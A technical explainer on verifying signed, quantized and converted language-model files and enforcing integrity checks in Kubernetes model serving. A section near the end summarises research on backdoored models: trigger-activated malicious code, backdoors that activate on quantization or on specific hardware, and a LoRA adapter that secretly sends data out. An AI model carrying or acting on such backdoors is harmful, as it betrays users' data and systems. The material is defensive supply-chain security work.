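Signing a short manifest takes milliseconds, but hashing the weights can take minutes. *Sentry* reports that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. The files came to 8.6 GB, so the slowest rate was about 0.33 GB per second. At that rate, hashing would take:

| Model size | Time |
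|---|---|
| 16 GB (about the size of `reader-8b`) | 48 seconds |
| 100 GB | 5 minutes |
| 1 TB | 50 minutes |

These figures are pessimistic, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256 and the signing program can hash several pieces at once. In an early benchmark, Sigstore split models into 1 GB shards and hashed them in parallel on a machine with 48 virtual processors. With enough processors, disk speed limits how fast the files can be hashed.

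A minute's delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more when a cluster starts extra servers to handle a surge in requests. Operators may then be tempted to skip the check. Two proposals therefore move hashing to the GPU, the chip that runs the model.

*Sentry* hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a tree. Its fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL using SHA-3, a newer hash function. For SHA-256, the gains across all methods ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the main test card and reached 52 times on an NVIDIA A100.

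The comparison favors the GPU because the baseline hashed the model sequentially on a machine with 64 processor cores. Parallel hashing on those cores would have narrowed the gap.

Copying all of GPT2-XL's weights into one continuous block before hashing took an extra 8.6 GB of memory, as much as the model itself. Hashing them in place took only 54 MB extra, so it is much more practical when the model nearly fills the GPU's memory.

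*Sentry*'s tree digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of `model.safetensors`, so the company couldn't compare it with the lab's existing manifest. The lab would have to publish a *Sentry* digest as well. *Sentry* works only on NVIDIA GPUs. Its model check covers the weights, so the company would still need to verify the template, tokenizer and configuration in the usual way, which takes almost no time because these files are so small.

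Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system that would also work on other makers' GPUs. They say it cuts the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but the text doesn't give the timings behind this claim. Their estimates for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. They expect 100 GB to take several minutes, but expect 10,000 models of 50 GB each to take 50 to 100 hours, which is about 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

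They also claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That can't include moving the weights to the GPU, which takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte at the transfer speed they give, 32 GB per second. A total of a few seconds for 100 GB is still plausible.

One aim of the design is to prevent anyone from changing a model between the check and its use. The sample code doesn't prevent this, because it reads the file to hash it and then opens it again to load it. *Sentry* provides better evidence that GPU hashing is fast, but its largest test model was about half the size of `reader-8b` on disk.

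## Trace a converted or quantized model back to its source

The lab's signature covers only the files the lab released, and many people who use an open-weight model run a different file. Suppose the company's lawyers want `reader-8b` on their laptops. The released weights need 16 GB of memory, more than most of the laptops have free, so a colleague downloads a 5 GB version from `example-quants`, a volunteer's account on Hugging Face. The digest of this file isn't in the lab's manifest. The company could verify the lab's signature on the original and the volunteer's signature on the copy, and still not know whether the copy was made from the original.

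### How quantization changes the file

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. `reader-8b` has 16-bit weights, and the laptop version uses 4 or 5 bits for most of them. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the conversion program splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. It then replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code. When the model runs, the software multiplies the code by the scale to get an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.04, four weights might change like this:

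| Original weight | Code | Weight the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 0.12 |
| −0.31 | −8 | −0.32 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.28 | 7 | 0.28 |

A slightly different scale would give some weights different codes. For most 4-bit types, the program searches for the scale that minimizes each block's overall error.

llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on ordinary computers, reads models from GGUF files. A GGUF file holds the weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings together. Its name usually includes the quantization type, such as `Q4_K_M` (mostly 4-bit) or `Q8_0` (8-bit). As Liu and Tsai point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the person who quantizes a model usually doesn't belong to the organization that signed the original weights.

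### What a provenance record adds to a signature

A provenance record lists the inputs, the process, the builder (the person or system that ran the process) and the output, with digests for the files, whereas a signature identifies only the signer.

A widely used format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of specifications from OpenSSF. It uses an in-toto statement, as OMS signatures do. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* explains that the statement ties the output's digest to a definition of the build and the details of one particular run. A simplified record for the laptop model might look like this:

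```
subject:                 reader-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf, DIGEST-Q4
buildDefinition
  buildType:             quantization with llama.cpp
  externalParameters:    type Q4_K_M
  internalParameters:    compiler settings
  resolvedDependencies:  DIGEST-FP16, DIGEST-IMATRIX, llama.cpp release
runDetails
  builder:               a GitHub job in example-quants/convert
  metadata:              run 412
```

Whoever requests the build chooses the external parameters, and the build system sets the internal ones. The dependencies are the files and tools used in the build.

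SLSA recommends this format but doesn't require it. Even at SLSA's third build level, the list of dependencies is only a best effort. An early version of the SLSA format also states that "there is no option but to trust the builder". Trusting the builder is easier when a hosted build service writes the record, because the volunteer can't simply edit it. If the volunteer converts the model on a home computer, the volunteer is the builder, and the company has only the volunteer's word for what was done.

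### Who makes each claim

A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX, a format from the security foundation OWASP, has a version for machine learning that covers models and datasets. SPDX, a similar format from the Linux Foundation, can also describe how a product was built. A bill of materials for the laptop model might list `reader-8b`, its license and the text used for calibration. The publisher usually writes the list. If the list includes digests, the company can compare them with its files, but it can't tell from the list whether the publisher left something out.

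*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system for cases where the company doesn't trust the model's producer, the hub or the cloud service that processes the model. The cloud service runs each step inside protected hardware, which can sign a statement about the software it loaded. Every change to the model must produce an authenticated record. A verifier decides in advance what the records should contain, and can then detect a missing step, steps in the wrong order or an unauthorized operator.

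Atlas shifts trust to the hardware and the service that stores the records. Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly and the service is honest, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. They tried their prototype on fine-tuning (further training) two models, BERT and bge-reranker, both much smaller than `reader-8b`.

| Record | Who makes the claim | What the company can check | What it has to trust |
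|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA provenance | The builder | The signature and the digests of the output and listed inputs | That the builder recorded the run honestly |
| CycloneDX or SPDX bill of materials | Usually the publisher | The digests of listed components, if there are any | That the list is accurate and complete |
| Atlas | The cloud service, with evidence from its hardware | The hardware's statement, the digests and the order of the steps | The hardware and the service that stores the records |

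Government guidance is less specific than any of these formats. NIST, the US standards agency, treats models and datasets as parts of a value chain in its generative AI profile (AI 600-1). The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, considers it an open question how records of a model's ancestry would fit into either. A company is therefore unlikely to get a detailed conversion record from a volunteer by citing a legal requirement.

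### One conversion as a chain of digests

The laptop model comes from a chain of steps, and a complete record would have a digest for every file along the way:

| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The lab trains and signs the model | The lab's own data and code | `DIGEST-WEIGHTS` and the rest of the lab's manifest |
| The volunteer converts it to a 16-bit GGUF file | The lab's files and a conversion program | `DIGEST-FP16` |
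| The volunteer runs the model on sample text | `DIGEST-FP16` and `DIGEST-TEXT` | `DIGEST-IMATRIX`, a calibration file |
| The volunteer quantizes the weights | `DIGEST-FP16`, `DIGEST-IMATRIX`, a recipe and a build of llama.cpp | `DIGEST-Q4` |

Liu and Tsai write the last step as a function:

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*).

Here *W* is the 16-bit weights, and *θ* is the recipe, which assigns a quantization type to each part of the model. *C* is the calibration file, and *M* is everything in the GGUF file besides the weights. *E* is the environment, which consists of the version of the quantization program, the compiler and its settings, and the processor type.

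Now suppose the volunteer quantizes the model honestly, then edits some of the quantized weights. The edited file has a different digest, `DIGEST-EDITED`. The volunteer signs a record that lists all the true inputs and gives `DIGEST-EDITED` as the output. The signature is valid, the digest matches the file, and the inputs trace back to the lab's signed manifest. Only the claim that these inputs produce this output is false, and verifying the signature doesn't test that claim. To show that it's false, someone has to repeat the quantization and get `DIGEST-Q4` instead.

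A different digest proves tampering only if every honest conversion of the same inputs produces the same bytes. Otherwise, the company can't tell whether a mismatch comes from an edit or from a different computer.

### What 198 popular repositories record

Liu and Tsai measured how many popular GGUF repositories disclose enough for such a check. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded ones on Hugging Face and dropped two that contained no weight file. They chose one file from each of the other 198, preferably a `Q4_K_M`, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, where GGUF keeps its metadata. To pass, a repository had to make the full-precision weights and any calibration file available, and record the version of the quantization program and its environment.

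None of the 198 passed, and none could have on metadata alone, because GGUF has no standard field for the environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their repositories. Nineteen cards listed the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those used two publishers' standard templates. No card listed the compiler, processor type or floating-point setting used for the quantization.

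The sources were much easier to obtain. For 148 repositories (75%), only the record of the version and environment was missing. This count is generous because it includes cases where the weights are in the declared base model's repository. If the file was made from a fine-tuned version, the base model's weights won't reproduce it. Only 111 repositories (56%) contained a full-precision GGUF file.

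The zero refers to what publishers record. According to Liu and Tsai, someone willing to guess the environment could still rebuild at least three of the 198 files. For 44 of the files, they had not established that the environment affects the result.

### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. All four belong to one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository contains the full-precision weights and the calibration file, and its card names the llama.cpp release. The models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows how many tensors (the arrays that hold a model's weights) matched exactly on an x86 machine, the processor type in most PCs and servers:

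| File | Tensors | Matched using the card | Matched with the recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B `Q4_K_M` | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B `Q4_K_M` | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B `Q4_K_M` | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B `Q8_0` | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B `Q8_0` | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B `Q8_0` | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B `Q8_0` | 339 | 339 | Not needed |
| Qwen2.5-7B `Q4_K_M` | 339 | 170 | Not needed |

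The card alone was enough for one file, and the card and recipe together were enough for seven. llama.cpp's `Q4_K_M` preset assigns a type to each tensor, but the publisher had changed some assignments to keep certain tensors at higher precision. The card still listed only "Q4_K_M". The actual types are in the header of the finished file, so a verifier can copy them from there.

The publisher offers the smallest of these models in 23 types. Liu and Tsai could not rebuild any of them from the model card, but rebuilt all 23 once they had the recipe. The same publisher had quantized one of IBM's Granite models with a different undisclosed recipe. Once Liu and Tsai had that recipe, the number of matching tensors in the model's `Q4_K_M` file rose from 263 to all 363.

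The last file in the table never matched. The publisher had made it with an older llama.cpp release, whose quantization code adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of machine, compiler and settings without finding the right one.

### Floating-point contraction

On a computer with an Arm processor, following the recipe with the default build of llama.cpp reproduced only 193 of the 335 tensors in the smallest model's `Q4_K_M` file. The cause was floating-point contraction, in which a compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation.

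Computers round the result of each operation, so merging two operations removes one rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to calculate 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23:

| Method | After the multiplication | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate operations | 1.2321, rounded to 1.23 | 0 |
| Merged operation | 1.2321, not rounded | 0.0021 |

Both results are legitimate, and the merged one is more accurate. But when the program searches for a block's scale, two candidates may be almost equally good. A tiny rounding difference can then change which one it selects, and the new scale changes the codes in the file.

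The compiler merged these operations by default on Arm but not on x86. With the setting `-ffp-contract=off`, both machines produced identical `Q4_K_M` files for the three newer models. Still, only five of the eight files matched on Arm. Two `Q8_0` files each had one tensor whose bytes differed, although they represented equal numbers.

Liu and Tsai also quantized a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights into four types on both machines. Three of the four types differed between the default builds, and all four matched with contraction off. With contraction off, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 10.750 instead of 10.744, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A developer proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp turn contraction off by default, but the project had not adopted the change as of September.

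### The calibration file

Errors in some weights harm a model more than errors in others. To find those weights, a converter can run the model on sample text and save the resulting statistics in a calibration file, which llama.cpp calls an importance matrix or "imatrix". The converter then counts errors in those weights more heavily when it searches for scales.

A verifier may not be able to recreate this file exactly, even from the same text. Liu and Tsai tried with the text that one model card links to, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly, although they typically differed by only about 0.006%. When they quantized the model with their own calibration file instead of the published one, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. Turning off contraction did not change the calibration file on the Arm machine.

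The volunteer therefore has to publish the calibration file and put its digest in the record. Liu and Tsai found that neither CycloneDX's format for machine learning nor Sharif's Internet-Draft requires this digest or a usable description of the environment. SLSA's format has fields that could hold both, but converters don't have to fill them in. The digest only identifies which calibration file the volunteer used. A malicious volunteer could choose calibration data that harms the model, and an exact rebuild would reproduce the harm.

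### Why an approximate match is weak evidence

If the environment is unknown, the company might accept a rebuilt file that is almost identical to the published one. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would let through. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, a change of environment altered 0.22% of the weights, most of them very slightly. Changing a 4-bit code by one step typically moved a weight about 20 times as far as the change of environment did. A statistical test could therefore detect randomly placed edits if there were enough of them.

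The test becomes less sensitive as the verifier allows for more environments. With the five pairs of environments that Liu and Tsai used to set its threshold, an attacker could make about two million random edits without detection. Targeted edits were even harder to catch. Liu and Tsai changed only the weights linked to one word, each by less than the test's threshold, and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The same method failed to change the answer to "two plus two equals". Sharif's draft allows error up to a limit in each layer of a quantized model, and edits like these could stay within it.

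The company could also save work by rebuilding only a random sample of the file's blocks. If an attacker has changed *m* of *N* blocks and the company checks *k*, the chance of finding at least one changed block is approximately

1 − e^(−*km*/*N*).

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million of the larger blocks that llama.cpp uses. If 100 of them have been changed, the company has to check about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one has been changed, it would have to check nearly the whole file for the same chance.

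Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact rebuilding. Under their proposal, the converter signs a list of all the inputs and the environment, and independent volunteers repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log. Most users would only read the log. The open-source tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs and publishes results from several machines for the files it handles.

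Rebuilders also have to check the rest of the GGUF file, because a file whose weights match a rebuilt copy perfectly can still carry malware. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights in their trial, because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's local path into the metadata, which makes whole-file digests differ. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned nearly 3.3 million public repositories and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, attackers hid a program for controlling Windows computers after the last tensor, where a comparison of weights would miss it. They later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program.

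### How Debian solved a similar problem

Debian, a free operating system, faced this problem with ordinary programs. Its users mostly install programs that are already compiled, and a signature from Debian doesn't show that a program matches its source code. Debian and its partners spent a decade removing differences between builds. In automatic tests of one Debian release, about 97% of packages are now identical when built twice under deliberately different conditions.

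Many of the differences between Debian builds came from timestamps, folder names and the order of files, which tools can standardize without changing what a program does. Debian records other details of the build environment in `.buildinfo` files so that someone else can recreate it. Quantization differences are in the weights themselves, and no tool can remove them afterwards. Converters therefore have to either use a setting that gives the same result everywhere or record their environment precisely.

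Debian's 97% measures whether two builds agree, whereas Liu and Tsai's zero for GGUF measures whether publishers recorded enough to attempt a rebuild. Their seven successes out of eight are closer to Debian's measure, but eight files from one unusually open publisher can't show how many GGUF files would rebuild.

The study also covers only Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights and one Granite model, all quantized on CPUs. Methods that quantize on a GPU, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not be repeatable in the same way. Liu and Tsai tested the conversion from a lab's own files to a 16-bit GGUF file for only one model. The output matched exactly, which gives some support for linking the volunteer's files to the lab's signature.

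### Backdoors in correctly traced models

If every link in the chain is verified, the company knows that the laptop model came from the lab's weights. Those weights may still contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a learned instruction to do something harmful whenever a trigger phrase appears. Malware scanners may miss it because they look for harmful code, and the backdoor is part of what the model has learned.

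Training such a model takes little compute. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that one researcher trained to behave normally except when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. On those requests, every output contained malicious code. Each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on one GPU.

A correct conversion can activate a backdoor. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues prepared full-precision models that behave normally until someone quantizes them. Rebuilding the quantized file would only confirm that the conversion was done correctly. The attack did not work when Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model, so it may not transfer easily to every model.

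Hardware can also change how a model behaves. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates weights that are harmless on an NVIDIA GPU but run a command on a Mac, because the two machines produce slightly different floating-point results. The company should therefore test the 5 GB file on the lawyers' laptops, even if it has already tested `reader-8b` on the cluster.

Adapters need the same scrutiny as full models. Most use LoRA, which represents the changes to a large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, but that is still enough for a backdoor. Red Hat (2026) describes a 35 MB adapter for a drug-research assistant that secretly sends confidential data to an outside address before it answers. Making it took one GPU and 270 training examples. The base model was clean,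 so testing it without the adapter would not have revealed the backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The company could run such a check on the consultancy's contracts adapter as well as verifying its signature.

### Lineage behind a publisher's name

When someone discovers a backdoor in a model, every model derived from it becomes suspect. A list of publishers won't identify them all, because companies build on one another's weights and release the results under new names. If the records of a model's origin are missing, the remaining evidence is in the models themselves.

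Cisco and a partner, VAIL, tested such evidence in August 2026 on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA documents which of these models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights, so the researchers could check their results against the known ancestry. Cisco used its Model Provenance Kit, which compares architecture, tokenizers and weights, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). VAIL compared the models' behavior.

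| Method | Models compared | Qwen's share of all models | Qwen's share of the closest matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (weights) | 184 | 12.0% | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| VAIL (behavior) | 1,159 | 14.9% | 28.1% | 1.89 |

Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry have the closest matches in the table. Both methods also found more Qwen matches for these models than for Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights or Meta's Llama. SecurityWeek's *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* uses the result to warn buyers who avoid Chinese models that a model from a US publisher may contain Qwen weights.

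The result supports that warning for groups of models but is weak evidence about any single model. Even for models known to descend from Qwen, more than 70% of the closest matches under either method came from other families. Models can also resemble each other because their developers used the same training data or teacher model. Cisco therefore treats a match as a reason to investigate further and asks publishers to list base models, datasets and teacher models in a bill of materials. For the Nemotron models, buyers can get a more definite answer from NVIDIA's documentation than from either fingerprint.

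## Check the files before the model starts serving

The lab's signed manifest and the volunteer's record of the conversion don't help if the company loads the files without checking them. Package managers, the programs that download and install software, often work this way. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) had 25 of them fetch popular packages through a server that inserted malicious code. With default settings, only the package manager for the Go language verified signatures. Six others could do so after extra configuration, nine had missing or incomplete code for checking signatures, and nine had no signatures to check. Pip is among those with missing or incomplete code, so for Python packages the company has to rely mainly on the hashes in its pins.

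The installer for Ruby packages checks signatures only if the user passes a trust policy with the option `-P` (Nesbitt, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, 2026). Nesbitt also describes the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision models. The project's own release process produced the first malicious releases, with valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no attestations. Investigators later used this difference to tell the two groups apart. An installer that required attestations would have refused the later batch but not the first releases.

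Checking by hand also takes knowledge that few users have. The project behind Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across many machines, has signed its container images since version 1.24. According to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), few people check the build records that can accompany these images, because they would need to know who builds each image, which identity signs its record and which repository it comes from.

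AI coding assistants don't do this work for their users either. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports that, in tests with six research software projects, assistants opened a signature, build record or similar evidence before installing in 9 of 1,920 trials and never ran a verification command. The company therefore needs a check that runs automatically every time a model server starts.

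### What each component sees

Suppose the company's cluster uses Kubernetes, and its operators run vLLM there through KServe, an open-source platform for serving models. A new server for `reader-8b` starts in six steps:

1. An operator submits a text description of a pod, a group of containers that run together on one machine.
2. Admission controllers read the description. These programs can accept it, change it or refuse it.
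3. Kubernetes chooses a machine for the pod.
4. The container runtime on that machine begins downloading the container images, each one just before its container starts.
5. Init containers do preparatory work and exit. KServe adds one called the storage initializer, which downloads the model's files into a folder that the pod's containers share.
6. The model server starts and loads the files.

An admission controller can refuse a pod before it uses any resources, and the person who submitted it sees the reason at once. In an example from SUSE, the message for an unsigned container image ends with "no signatures found for image". But in step 2 the admission controller has only the model's address, because the bytes don't arrive until step 5.

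That delay is enough to defeat the check if the address can point to a different version later. Suppose an admission controller looks up `main` at 10:00:00, finds a correctly signed version of `reader-8b` and admits the pod. The pod then waits 40 seconds for a machine with a free GPU. If someone moves `main` during that time, the storage initializer downloads an unchecked version. The admission controller could write the digest of the signed version into the pod's description, but only a component that handles the downloaded bytes can check them against that digest. Using a full commit hash in the address fixes which version is requested, but the storage initializer still accepts whatever files the remote server returns.

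Some clusters add another lookup. *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* describes a download step that takes a registered model name and version, gets the files' location from a registry, and then downloads them. With this step, the pod's description doesn't even show which site the files will come from.

### Four ways to deliver a model

Models can also travel as container images. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) maintains the standard format for these, and an image can hold weights as easily as a program. The July 2026 study *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* compares four delivery paths in KServe:

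| Path | Form of address | What fetches the files | Does the machine keep a copy? | Can an admission check cover the files? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar | `oci://` | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume | `oci+native://` | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image download | `oci+fetch://` | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Ordinary download | `s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://` | Storage initializer | No | No |

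A modelcar is an extra container that holds the model and runs beside the server for as long as the pod exists. An image volume needs no extra container because Kubernetes makes an image's contents available to the server as a read-only folder. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4639*, one purpose of image volumes is to keep a model separate from the programs that process it. The feature was still off by default when Kubernetes (2025) announced the beta that April. It has been on by default since version 1.35 and stable since version 1.36.

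Both of these paths put the image's address in the pod's description, where an admission controller can read it. If the address contains a digest, the runtime fetches the same image that the controller approved. If it contains a tag, someone can move the tag between the approval and the fetch, just as with `main`.

An admission check is no more useful for `oci+fetch://` than for an ordinary download. Although this path also delivers a container image, the storage initializer fetches that image itself after admission.

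Security tools have been slow to support image volumes. *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI use cases*, published in August 2025 by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and KServe, listed Sigstore signature checks for such content as incomplete. Red Hat's feature request *Add RHACS Support for Detecting and Scanning OCI Image Volumes (OpenShift 4.20)* reports that the company's cluster security product showed image volumes as "unknown". Some admission controllers need custom configuration to read the addresses of image volumes, so operators should test that theirs does.

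### What the KServe study measured

Georgii Kliukovkin, who wrote the study, also built the `oci+native://` and `oci+fetch://` paths, and published the test programs and raw data so others could repeat the work. The tests compared modelcars, image volumes and ordinary downloads, but not `oci+fetch://`. They ran on one rented server with 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The model store was on the same server, so the tests included no internet delay.

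The test files had 2, 14 and 140 GB, about the size of the 16-bit weights of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. They consisted almost entirely of random data, plus a tiny working model that could answer a request. The table shows the median number of seconds until the first answer:

| Path | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | First | 38.6 | 443.4 | 4,585.5 |
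| Image volume | Repeat | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Modelcar | First | 59.6 | 363.3 | 4,603.0 |
| Modelcar | Repeat | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Download | First | 39.6 | 137.8 | 2,318.8 |
| Download | Repeat | 30.0 | 128.4 | 2,441.6 |

A repeat start of the 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds from an image volume and 40.7 minutes by download, a 208-fold difference. The machine keeps the image after the first start, whereas the storage initializer downloads everything again. The first start is slower with an image, taking about twice as long at 140 GB, because the runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it in a second pass. Using images therefore saves a lot of time in a cluster that often adds servers on machines that have run the model before, but loses time in one that starts each model only once per machine.

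The 208-fold difference applies only to delivery. Real 70-billion-parameter weights would also have to be loaded into GPU memory, which adds the same time on every path. Kliukovkin also left out KServe's optional cache for downloaded models, which could prevent many repeat downloads.

A second test measured what it costs to compute a SHA-256 digest of the downloaded files:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
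|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 2,219.8 s (change under 0.1%) |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing the files during the download adds almost no time because the processor would otherwise be waiting for the disk, but hashing them afterwards means reading them again. The 14 GB model fitted in the server's memory and could be reread from there, but the server had to read most of the 140 GB model from disk again.

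The exact percentages depend on this slow disk. The 140 GB download ran at about 63 MB per second, and even the slowest hashing rate in *Sentry*'s tests was five times that. On a cluster that downloads several gigabytes per second, one processor core couldn't hash that fast, so the storage initializer would have to hash several files at once. The 14 GB results deserve less weight. The download alone took 190 seconds in this test, while a complete first start took 138 seconds in the other, probably because data left in memory sped up one test more than the other. The advice to hash during the download is still sound, since it avoids a full read from disk.

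Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's storage initializer check digests and OMS signatures in this way. As of July 2026, the KServe community had accepted the `oci+native://` path but was still reviewing `oci+fetch://` and the verification proposal. The company should check its KServe version's release notes for the feature before relying on it.

### An acceptance rule for `reader-8b`

An acceptance rule states what must be true before a server may load a model. CoSAI wants the user of a model to write it, since users can then react quickly when someone compromises a supplier. If a thief steals the lab's signing key, for example, the company can stop accepting that key the same day. Its rule for `reader-8b` could look like this:

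```
model name:        reader-8b
version:           1.2
manifest digest:   sha256:DIGEST-MANIFEST
accepted signer:   the release job of example-lab/reader-8b on main
login provider:    GitHub
on any error:      refuse to start
```

The manifest digest covers the complete list of files, so one value is enough for the whole model. Each part of the rule stops a different mistake or attack:

| Situation | What stops it |
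|---|---|
| Someone moves `main` to a version the company hasn't tested | Manifest digest |
| An operator copies a new digest from a false download page | Accepted signer |
| An operator enters the digest of another model from the same lab | Model name |
| An operator enters the digest of an older release | Version |
| An intruder deletes the signature file | Refusal on any error |
| The checking program crashes | Refusal on any error |

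If the digest in the rule is correct, the files can't differ from the ones the company approved. The other entries matter mostly when operators update the rule, because they might enter a wrong digest. They matter even more to a team that leaves the digest out so that updates arrive automatically. Checking only the signer would accept everything the lab has ever signed, including old versions with known flaws. Kliukovkin therefore proposes also comparing the model's name, and its version if the signed statement contains one.

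The signer's identity has to match exactly. IBM's instructions for its Granite models spell the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com` in one sentence and `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` in the command below it. An operator should test the rule on a correctly signed model first, because a difference in capitalization could block a valid model and cause an outage.

The contracts adapter needs a rule too. The company can write one for the folder that combines the adapter with `reader-8b`, and name its own release job as the accepted signer. It also has to limit who can edit these rules, since anyone who can change the expected digest can get other files accepted. In Kliukovkin's proposal, only people with cluster-wide permissions can change a single team's policy.

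### Tools that enforce such a rule

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces Sigstore's "model validation operator", which checks models already on a disk attached to the cluster. (In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that automates administrative work.) The company's staff first write a `ModelValidation` entry with the paths of the model and its signature, the signer's identity and the login provider. They then add the label `validation.rhtas.redhat.com/ml: "true"` to every pod whose model should be checked.

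When someone creates a pod with this label, the program adds an init container that verifies the model with OpenSSF's `model_signing`. If verification fails, the model server never starts. The check reads every file from disk, which would take about two minutes for `reader-8b` at the disk speed in the KServe study.

The label is the weak point. If a pod lacks it, Kubernetes starts the pod as usual and nobody gets a warning. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The company could close this gap with an admission policy that refuses any model server without the label. The program also has no setting for an expected digest, so it would accept an older signed version of `reader-8b`. When Sigstore introduced the program, it was in early "alpha" and allowed only one `ModelValidation` entry in each namespace, a subdivision of a cluster. Red Hat now distributes it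 to customers.

For models in image volumes, an admission policy can do the whole check. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a working one for a cluster without internet access. It uses Kyverno, an open-source admission controller, and makes four demands of every model image:

- The address points to the cluster's internal registry and contains a SHA-256 digest.
- The image has a signature from the site's own key.
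- The image has a bill of materials with a signature from the same key.
- The bill of materials declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT license.

Mikhalev tests the policy with seven pods every day and after every change. On October 18, 2026, Kyverno admitted the correct one and refused the other six. One of those had no signature, one had a stranger's signature and one had no bill of materials. The policy also refused a correctly signed model because its bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL, which a signature check alone would have missed. The license check depends on an honest declaration, and the same person may have signed both the image and the declaration.

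These rules apply only to image volumes. A pod that downloads its model from Hugging Face has no image volume, so they would not stop it. Mikhalev's cluster has no route to the internet, so such a download would fail anyway. The company's cluster has internet access, so it would need another rule that allows only `oci+native://` addresses.

### Warning or refusing

A check "fails closed" if any problem prevents the model from starting, and "fails open" if the model starts anyway. Kliukovkin's proposal has a mode for each. In enforcement mode, the storage initializer stops the pod if there is a mismatch, the signature is missing, or the checking program can't finish. This strictness is necessary because an intruder who controls the storage can delete the signature. In warning mode, the pod starts and KServe records the problem. Warnings help a team find models that lack signatures, but they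 don't stop a tampered model from answering questions, so the proposal gives this mode a time limit.

A check can also fail open by accident. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 at Nx, a project that makes build tools. Nx had set its package manager, pnpm, to wait seven days before installing any new release, but had also pinned an old version of pnpm that didn't support the setting. That version ignored the waiting period and installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The stolen credentials contributed to a malicious Nx release a week later. Because the configuration file looked correct, exposing the problem would have required a test with something the check should refuse, such as Mikhalev's six faulty pods.

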